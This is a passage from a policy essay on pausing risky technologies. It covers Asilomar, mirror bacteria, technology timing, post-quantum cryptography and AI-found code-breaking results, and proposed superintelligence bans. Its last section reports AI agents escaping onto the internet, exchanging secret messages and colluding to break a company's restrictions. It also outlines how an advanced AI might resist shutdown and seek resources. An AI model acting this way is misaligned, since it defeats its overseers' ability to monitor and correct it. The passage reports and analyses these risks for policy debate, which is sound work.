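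The people who called the halt did not know this, and they had good reasons for caution at the time. It is less clear whether the halt was worth the trouble. Berg later thought it had slowed progress only briefly and had earned the public's trust. But in March 1977, while Congress was debating new laws, an interviewer asked him whether he regretted speaking out. He said he did not know what he would answer "if I had to do it over again", according to Distillations. Fredrickson considered the scientists' decision honourable but thought it led to a "dangerous overreaction".

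### Who and what Asilomar left out

Berg chose the final guest list for Asilomar himself. Fredrickson later wished that, before the guidelines came out, the molecular biologists had consulted more experts on infection, who understood better how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The narrow choice of experts therefore probably made the rules stricter than necessary.

Others objected that scientists should not have been making the decision alone. In an open letter to the meeting, the group Science for the People called for the halt to continue until the public had a larger role. The participants never formally discussed the letter, whose signatories included molecular biologists. Fifty years later the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy argued that Asilomar had reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide the rules for a new technology, and that physical risks should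 be their main concern. She also argued that the participants failed to foresee the complex controversies that later arose around the world, according to a summary of her view in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that nobody from China or the Global South attended.

The organisers deliberately left out the ethics of genetic engineering. Berg and Singer explain that the meeting was short and that uses such as altering human genes were still speculative. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaigning site GMWatch (2025), complained that they had dealt with "the means, not the ends". The organisers' defence is reasonable for gene therapy, which was many years away, but weaker for biological weapons, which several countries had already made by other methods.

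Cobb reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. Discussing weapons there would probably not have stopped that programme, since the Biological Weapons Convention did not, but it might have made the other scientists less ready to assume that the treaty had dealt with the problem. In 1982 the NIH committee again relied on the convention when it declined to add a ban on weapons work to the guidelines.

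Commercial interests were another gap. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, people would have seen the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves as a way of getting rich. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces both the commercial hopes and the safety fears to experiments by two of Berg's graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow.

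Even people who admire Asilomar doubt that it would work again. Berg thought it succeeded because scientists raised the alarm themselves and agreed on a plan before a permanent opposition could form. He did not expect such a meeting to resolve disputes over embryo research or modified crops, where people disagree about values and money as well as safety. In a report by Michigan Public (2025), one interviewee also found it hard to imagine repeating Asilomar now that tools for altering genes are cheap and widely available.

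### What mirror bacteria would be

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from "right-handed" units and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium could come only from a laboratory.

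On its own, a mirror bacterium would work just like the ordinary bacterium it was modelled on. The danger comes from how it would interact with other living things, whose defences often depend on molecules fitting together. An immune system might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, much as a left glove does not fit a right hand.

Immune cells normally cut a germ's proteins into pieces and display them to alert other cells. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted cutting and did not reliably trigger antibody production. Ordinary bacteria often slip through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria that got in the same way might keep multiplying until they killed their host. Animals and plants appear to have similar weaknesses, so one kind of mirror bacterium might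 infect many species.

Mirror bacteria might also have few natural enemies. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many microbes that eat bacteria might leave them alone, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. Many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them, which would be one clear handicap. But some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria can live on these.

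Nobody can test the whole argument, because no mirror bacterium exists. The biochemist Michael Kay, one of the scientists behind the warning, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information "to make a definitive estimate" of the risk. Adamala and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out" deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, which is weaker than predicting them.

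*Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, an article in The Scientist, estimates that a mirror bacterium could be made within ten to thirty years for about half a billion dollars. Chemists can already make some large mirror-image proteins and fairly long strands of mirror DNA, and other researchers are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Both kinds of work can bring mirror life closer, even if the researchers aren't trying to create it.

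### The warning of December 2024

The 38 scientists who published the warning in *Science* included specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity, as well as people who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Most of the 38 were sceptical of the danger at first, but became deeply concerned after studying it. They set out their evidence in a longer technical report released at the same time.

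Recombinant DNA research was able to resume because participants at Asilomar looked for ways to make the organisms safer to use. Adamala and colleagues considered the same solution for mirror bacteria but concluded that no version would be safe enough to make. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a substance that does not exist in nature, but the bacteria might evolve a way around this, or someone might make a mistake. Several such safeguards would lower the risk of escape without removing it, and another laboratory could copy the work and leave them out.

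They did not think people could rely on defences after a release either. Drugs or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. The technical report, as quoted by the journalist Micah Hanks, concluded that releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm.

The scientists therefore wanted funders to refuse support for any attempt to create mirror bacteria, and governments to consider monitoring sales of the chemical building blocks. But they wanted most related research to continue.

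| What they would stop | What they would let continue |
|---|---|
| Any mirror organism, even one with built-in safeguards | Mirror-image molecules for medicine and research |
| A complete mirror genome, or an equivalent set of genes | Most work on building ordinary cells from non-living parts |
| A set of mirror proteins complete enough to build a mirror cell | Work on detection and defences that needs no mirror organism |

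Under this division, researchers give up little. Mirror-image drugs could last longer in the body because enzymes do not easily break them down, as the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains. Mirror bacteria might help manufacture such drugs, but chemists can make the molecules in other ways.

### From the warning to official bodies

In February 2025 about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting. The organisers tried to correct some of its faults by inviting social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and participants from six continents. They also put biological weapons on the agenda. The scientists in 1975 had agreed on a joint statement, but the 2025 participants had too many subjects to do the same. They published 27 "entreaties" instead, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released,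 echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

One of these was the entreaty against creating mirror life. An entreaty needed support from only 10 per cent of attendees, so publication alone does not show that most of them agreed. But biosafetynow, a website that campaigns for tighter control of dangerous research, reports broad agreement at the meeting on drawing red lines around mirror life. Some of the scientists who wrote the warning also planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to examine its findings.

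UNESCO's bioethics committee and the WHO then took up the subject. The committee called for a moratorium, but both bodies can only advise countries.

The hardest disagreements are about how early to stop. One case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror-image drugs easier to produce, but it would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues do not name it among the things nobody should build, so a rule against complete sets of mirror genes and proteins would allow it. But they also want anyone trying to create mirror bacteria to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps, and a mirror ribosome would leave fewer of them.

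Researchers who doubt the danger can fairly ask for more evidence, but the most decisive test would be to make a mirror bacterium. Scientists at Asilomar had a similar problem, because the experiments they feared were the ones that could show how dangerous the work was. They could start with weakened organisms and relax the rules as results came in. Researchers on mirror life can study how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, which would help test the most important part of the case for a halt. Strong immune responses would make that case much weaker. If there were none, it would still be uncertain whether the bacteria could survive and spread in the wild.

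### What made each halt possible

The scientists of 1974 overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA, and the scientists of 2024 may have done the same with mirror bacteria. But an unnecessary ban would do much less harm in the case of mirror bacteria. A permanent ban on recombinant DNA would have meant giving up the bacteria that now make insulin, along with much of modern biology. If mirror bacteria are harmless, banning them would deprive people of one organism whose likely products they can make by other means. Justifying a halt therefore takes much less evidence for mirror bacteria, provided that the halt does not spread to the medicines and research that the scientists want to protect.

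The incentives also differ. Molecular biologists in 1974 wanted to continue their research, and agreeing on safety rules was the quickest way back to work. Their eagerness helped bring the pause to an orderly end but would have made it hard to extend. Few researchers have built a career on making mirror bacteria, so few would lose much by stopping. But nobody gains by reaching an agreement either, and governments and funders will have to stay interested in a danger that may never appear.

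In both cases a few funders had a lot of influence. The NIH could enforce its guidelines in the 1970s because it paid for most of the work, and an American scientist who lost its support would have had few other sources of money. No single agency has that much influence over mirror biology, because laboratories in several countries have the relevant skills, so funders in all of them would need similar rules. Making a mirror bacterium is expected to cost half a billion dollars, which makes such rules easier to enforce for now, because a scientist could hardly raise that much without explaining what it was for.

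Military gain is the most uncertain of these conditions. A mirror bacterium would make a poor weapon for most purposes because its users could not keep it away from their own people and crops. That should discourage a government that weighs the consequences. But the Soviet Union stockpiled smallpox, which could also have spread back to its own population. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would not see uncontrolled spread as a drawback.

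Such a group could not afford the work today. But if the cost halved every four years, it would fall from half a billion dollars to about $16 million in 20 years, which a wealthy individual could pay. Refusing grants would then achieve much less, and a lasting halt would have to depend more on the controls that Adamala and colleagues suggested for the ingredients, such as a ban on making complete mirror genomes and checks on who buys the building blocks.

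## When to act, and in what order technologies should arrive

Work on mirror bacteria is easiest to stop now, while nobody has made one and few careers depend on them. But this is also when scientists know least about the danger. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that most new technologies pose this problem. People know too little about a technology's effects early on to steer it well, and by the time they know enough, companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist change. If this Collingridge dilemma is as severe as it sounds, planning is always either ill-informed or too late.

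*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that governments have often managed risks well when the technology was new but did harm in a familiar way. A new type of factory still gives off known pollutants, so regulators can predict much of the damage. They tend to start late, for example after millions of dirty cars are on the road, and then catch up. The article points out that this counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay. It might not withstand a similar delay in controlling an organism that copies itself.

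Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma, also has a better record than he expected. Its accidents are hard to predict because they are rare and complicated, but the few skilled organisations that run the reactors can build in several layers of protection. By the article's figures, radiation from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima will kill almost nobody. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer, while American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. However, reactor operators could learn from many small failures, which would not be possible with a technology whose first failure might be a catastrophe.

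The article also finds that risks are easier to manage when they come from research itself, as with recombinant DNA, rather than from products already in use. They are harder to manage when the technology does harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people react, or when the technology is a broad capability with no clear limits. By these standards, mirror bacteria are hard to understand but fairly easy to control, because only a laboratory could make them.

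### Ways around the dilemma

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. A funder that pays for a project one stage at a time can stop after any stage. But nobody can recall a published method or an organism that has spread, so publishing a method or releasing an organism needs much more evidence beforehand.

Monitoring can provide some of that evidence while a technology is still easy to change. It costs little compared with building defences, and for nanotechnology it may be enough for now.

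A government can also decide in advance what it will do if certain evidence appears. This avoids part of the dilemma, because lawmakers agree on the rule while few people have a stake in the technology, and apply it once they know more. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, worked somewhat like this. Its members first agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, and to review the science at least every four years. As the evidence pointed to worse damage, they agreed in 1990 that rich countries would stop using the chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996.

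Such a rule is useful only if the evidence arrives early enough. If a government needs two years to pass a law and three more to build a defence, it has to act on a sign that appears at least five years before the danger. A rule triggered by the first mirror cell would give no warning, while one triggered by the first mirror ribosome would give some but might halt useful drug research for a danger that never came. Outsiders must also be able to observe the sign, since people who profit from the technology will have reason to deny that it has appeared.

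### Slowing the danger and speeding up the defence

Planners may know what they want in place before a technology arrives, even if they cannot foresee how it will work. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that people probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial value from being developed, but can affect when it arrives. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. This policy is now called differential technology development. In biotechnology, it would mean promoting vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

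Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper, *Differential Technology Development*. They describe three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from a danger that already exists. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, as a containment building does for a reactor. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. Their main precedent is a case of substitution, in which governments have supported low-emission energy sources ahead of fossil fuels.

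The energy example is also a partial answer to Collingridge. Coal had been entrenched for more than a century when solar power became cheap, but solar power still reduced demand for it. People who depend on a harmful technology have less reason to resist giving it up if they have a substitute. Sandbrink and colleagues accept that the policy requires people to foresee how technologies will affect each other and to be able to change when they arrive, but conclude that both are sometimes possible.

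In practice the categories can be hard to separate. A program that predicts how a virus will mutate could help both a vaccine maker and someone trying to defeat the vaccine. A safety technology can also increase the total danger if it leads many more people to use something that is still risky. Funders therefore have to ask who will use a discovery first and how quickly others can copy it, as well as what its inventors intend.

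### The window of vulnerability

The time between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the arrival of a defence against it is the window of vulnerability. If the chance of disaster in each year of the window is q, and the window lasts w years, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>w</sup>

Suppose the danger arrives in year 10, the defence arrives in year 18, and the chance of disaster is 2 per cent a year in between. The table shows how different policies would change the total chance of disaster.

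| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 18 | 8 | 15% |
| Delay both by ten years | Year 20 | Year 28 | 8 | 15% |
| Bring the defence forward five years | Year 10 | Year 13 | 3 | 6% |
| Delay only the danger by five years | Year 15 | Year 18 | 3 | 6% |
| Delay only the danger by ten years | Year 20 | Year 18 | 0 | 0% |
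| Delay the danger by four years and the defence by twelve | Year 14 | Year 30 | 16 | 28% |

A ban shortens the window only if it delays the danger by more than it delays the defence. Reynolds feared that a broad ban would lead to the case in the last line of the table, because law-abiding researchers would stop work on countermeasures while hidden projects continued. This outcome is most likely when the defence requires the same knowledge as the weapon.

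Delay helps when safety work can continue without the dangerous technology. For example, scientists have proposed a halt on creating mirror bacteria. If that halt holds, it would delay the danger while work on defences could continue.

Delaying both by the same amount can also change the risk, for reasons the table leaves out. If governments used the ten extra years to secure laboratories and halved the yearly risk, the total would fall from 15 to about 8 per cent. But a delay also prolongs existing dangers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes the risk of going through a change from the risk of remaining in a dangerous condition, which grows the longer the condition lasts. If the defence would also end a natural pandemic risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting ten more years for it would add about one percentage point.

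The table also assumes that the defence works perfectly. If it stopped only three disasters in four, a risk of 0.5 per cent a year would remain, and about 32 years at that rate would be as dangerous as the original eight-year window. Holding back the dangerous technology is worth more when the defence is partial, and may still be worth more long after the defence arrives.

### Whether every technology arrives in the end

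Leaving a dangerous technology undeveloped forever would keep the window from opening, but Bostrom doubts that people can do this. His technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. If he is right, permanently giving up one technology would require ending technological progress in general. Otherwise, planners can affect only when the technology arrives and what arrives before it.

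Some technologies have stayed undeveloped for decades despite having supporters. In the late 1950s, American scientists began designing Project Orion, a spacecraft to be propelled by nuclear explosions. A 1963 treaty banned such explosions in space, the project ended two years later, and nobody has built such a spacecraft. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. American regulators effectively barred vaccines against group A streptococcus, a common bacterium, for about 25 years from 1979, after an early trial suggested that vaccination might cause rheumatic fever.

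These cases do not refute the conjecture, because it has no deadline. Some may owe as much to weak demand as to restraint. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, despite wide agreement among scientists that nobody should yet try to create them. But a government choosing a policy needs to know whether a halt can last long enough to be useful. A sixty-year halt would give enough time to develop many defences, even if the technology eventually arrived.

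### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there could be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists did not know in advance that nuclear bombs would need rare materials, so in this respect humanity was lucky.

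Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes or solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would welcome mass destruction. If only one person in 100 million wanted to cause it, there would be about 80 such people in the world. If each had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, at least one would almost certainly succeed that year.

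Neither persuasion nor a research ban would be enough against a weapon this easy to make, because a single exception could cause a disaster. Bostrom therefore considers a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software would look for signs of forbidden activity and alert officers, who could intervene. He presents this as a thought experiment and acknowledges that it could be used for oppression, a danger Cremer and Kemp also stress.

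The system would also make many mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would have about 8,000 innocent people to investigate. A higher threshold for flagging people would reduce that number but miss more attackers. Dangerous activity would also be hard to recognise if the weapon were new.

Nobody knows whether there is a technology that would, by default, destroy the civilization that invents it. That possibility is a reason to look for dangerous technologies early, but a poor reason to build a system of mass surveillance now. For most known dangers, governments can monitor a scarce material or service instead of everyone's daily life, as they do with uranium and could do with synthetic DNA. Mass surveillance would merit serious consideration only if a weapon required no scarce material or service and no defence against it worked.

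### What people give up by waiting

Risk researcher Seth Baum's *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014) describes a choice between using a technology that might destroy civilisation and suffering through life without it. He argues that the right choice depends on how large the risk is and how bad life would be without the technology. A person who is poor and seriously ill might accept a gamble that a healthy person would refuse, and the same may be true of a society.

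One of his examples is stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. Without it, warming might in some scenarios make much of the world's land at times too hot and humid for people to survive without shelter. But the particles last only about five to ten years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly and a second catastrophe would hit people already weakened by the first.

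If society started spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere while greenhouse gases kept building up, stopping suddenly would become more dangerous each decade, even though the particles wash out within years. That danger would make the programme hard to end, as would the interests that worried Collingridge. A small trial would avoid this problem but would reveal little about the effects of a full programme.

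Waiting for more evidence does not always resolve the dilemma. In 1974 astronomers in Puerto Rico sent a radio message towards stars 25,000 light years away. As Baum notes, nobody knows whether contact with an alien civilisation would help or harm humanity, and a reply could not arrive for almost 50,000 years.

Baum also lists technologies that promise large benefits without a significant risk of catastrophe, including fusion power and designs that use fewer resources. Developing these is often the best way out of the dilemma, because it reduces the need for the risky option. For example, cheap clean energy would leave less warming for geoengineering to offset, so a society that had it would lose less by forgoing geoengineering.

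### Encryption built before the machine that could break it

Banks, websites and messaging services protect data with methods such as RSA, which relies on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that multiply to make a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could find these primes. Such a computer could also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common method. Nobody has yet built one that powerful, but cryptographers have developed replacements for both methods, known as post-quantum cryptography. The US standards agency, NIST, finalised the first three standards in August 2024 (NIST, 2024).

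Encryption methods that resist quantum attack run on ordinary computers, so they could be in place before quantum computers can break the old ones. Drexler's active shields, by contrast, would have had to wait for assemblers. Encryption is also a favourable case because designers knew from Shor's work, decades in advance, what kind of attack to expect, and because engineers can often replace the old methods with a software update.

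Defenders still have to start early. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality, under which an organisation is already too late if

years its data must stay secret + years it needs to switch > years until the old encryption fails

For example, a hospital may need to keep records private for 20 years and take nine years to switch. If a quantum computer that can read them arrives in 25 years, records that a thief copied in the last four years before the switch would still be sensitive. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Stored data is therefore vulnerable before such a computer exists.

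NIST published its plan for the switch in October 2026, in Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) reports that NIST will discourage the use of RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that it will disallow them after 2035. If those dates held, the switch would be complete 41 years after Shor's discovery.

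### The lattice results

The defence can also develop weaknesses. Several of the new standards rely on the difficulty of certain problems about finding points in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes the standards more efficient but gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. The running time of the best earlier attacks grows roughly exponentially with the size of the problem. For one family of structured lattices, the new attack's running time grows much more slowly, as n<sup>O(log n)</sup>, where n measures the size of each structured part. Making those parts larger would therefore add far less security than cryptographers had believed.

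The attack does not break the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding parts, so the slower growth does not directly apply to them. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

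But CIRG expected the attack to improve, and advised changes to how organisations switch. It recommended that they choose the highest security level they can support and combine methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break each one. CIRG also wanted NIST to standardise a wider range of methods, including less efficient ones. CIRG advised against delaying the switch, because a quantum computer could break the existing methods with far fewer resources.

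An earlier result supports the case for variety. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July researchers using an Anthropic model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) recommends building systems whose encryption methods engineers can replace without interrupting service. This applies Collingridge's advice, since an organisation that can easily replace a method does not have to know in advance which one will fail.

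### A threat from another direction

Two days after the lattice results, American security agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not say which encryption methods are affected, though some outside experts suspect a common type of elliptic curve.

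Planners designed the new cryptographic standards to resist quantum computers, but the first serious threat to the old methods may have come from AI. The new standards help against both because they depend on different mathematics from the old methods. The deadlines for switching, however, are moving earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their target for finishing their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST will soon issue earlier deadlines, little more than a month after publishing the old ones. He warns that a rushed switch could itself take important systems offline.

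The American government has also tried to slow AI-powered cryptography research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News and based on anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused such research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering further rules, including security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the same research.

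The pause makes sense for new attacks on old encryption, since a leak could help criminals before websites have switched to the new standards. Pausing tests of those standards makes less sense, because defenders need to find any weaknesses in them before the whole internet depends on them. CIRG wants AI companies to do more of this testing and to share the results, including which methods resisted attack.

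Even a well-designed pause has little time to work. Some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones, while Anthropic and OpenAI may need until the middle of 2027 to finish switching, and most organisations will take longer. The 90-day figure is a rough guide at best, because it describes AI models in general and not their skill at code-breaking. But if it is even roughly right, others could find the same weaknesses while much of the internet still relies on the old methods.

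## The proposals to prohibit superintelligent AI

The pause that the NSA requested covers only code-breaking. Some lawmakers want to go much further and prohibit superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, because they fear that people could not control it. A system cannot reach its goal once someone switches it off, and money and computing power would help with most goals. A capable system might therefore resist shutdown and seek resources even if nobody had designed it to. If it were also better than humans at hacking, persuasion and planning, people might be unable to stop it. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind a British bill, told Parliament that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

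Supporters of a ban point to recent incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes one at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose track of its systems for a while, but weaker evidence that a future system could escape permanently, because we learn little from it about what people could do once they had noticed.

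### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the more than 1,000 people who signed. No leading company paused, and no government required a pause. Musk launched his own AI company a few months later.

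The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, had no time limit. It called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, whose words a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes. The statement did not name anyone to judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

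That draft became a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Existing data centres could still train new models. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence itself, and Sobel introduced his bill in Britain.

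| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would enforce it | What stays legal | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Companies, or governments if companies did not act | Existing models and most AI research | After six months or more |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | AI short of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
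| American bill | Superintelligence for good, and advanced AI development for now | A new federal department | Less advanced AI, and later any advanced systems the department approves | The pause ends once safety rules are in place, but the ban has no end date |
| British bill | Superintelligence, large gains in certain dangerous skills, and automated AI research | The Home Secretary | AI development that takes the required precautions | No end date |

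### The American bill

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

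Development of the most advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors argue that the pause would hold companies to their own promises, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind.

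Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, though the sponsors could reintroduce it.

### The British bill

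The campaign group ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft ControlAI published, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition is narrower than the American one and would not cover an AI that was brilliant at mathematics but could not threaten the state.

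Nobody could safely test whether a system could defeat the army, so most of the draft deals with earlier warning signs, which it calls precursors. The government would monitor computing power by requiring large suppliers to record who uses their chips and for what. Developers would have to take precautions against large improvements in their systems' ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money, or develop dangerous technologies such as weapons. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI without a person approving each stage, would be a crime.

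A person who deliberately or recklessly worked towards superintelligence could get a life sentence, and a company could be fined 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Inspectors could enter company premises and test a model without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule.

The draft does not accept safety measures as an alternative to the ban. Good intentions would not be a defence, and a court would give a developer no credit for precautions meant to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one. The government would still need a plan for keeping essential services running if someone built a superintelligence anywhere in the world despite the ban, and would have to rehearse it every six months.

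More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September asking him to support the bill and to seek a treaty while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support. Parliament had scheduled this one's next debate for 13 November, but it had not become law by early December. Another MP, Ben Lake, has called for restrictions and a treaty (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

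### Calls for a treaty

Both bills would require their governments to seek a worldwide ban, since a company could otherwise move its work abroad. ControlAI's draft does not cover work done wholly outside the United Kingdom. It calls for a treaty with inspections and measures to persuade non-member countries to join.

World leaders discussed weaker commitments at the United Nations in September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for cooperation and common standards for testing models. None of these statements commits a country to stop anything. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed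 them but wanted every country to license AI companies and halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself.

The most detailed draft treaty came in 2025 from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone can use to train a model, tracks AI chips and restricts research that could lead to superintelligence.

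### Enforcing a limit through chips

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A few companies design these chips, one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company builds the machines needed to print their finest circuits. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so satellites and power records can reveal them. Inspectors could then check what the chips were doing. Under some proposals, the parties would each hold a digital key to the others' AI data centres, and any of them could shut down the others' work by withholding its key.

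A training limit is a cap on the total number of calculations in a training run, which is roughly

calculations = chips × calculations per second per chip × seconds

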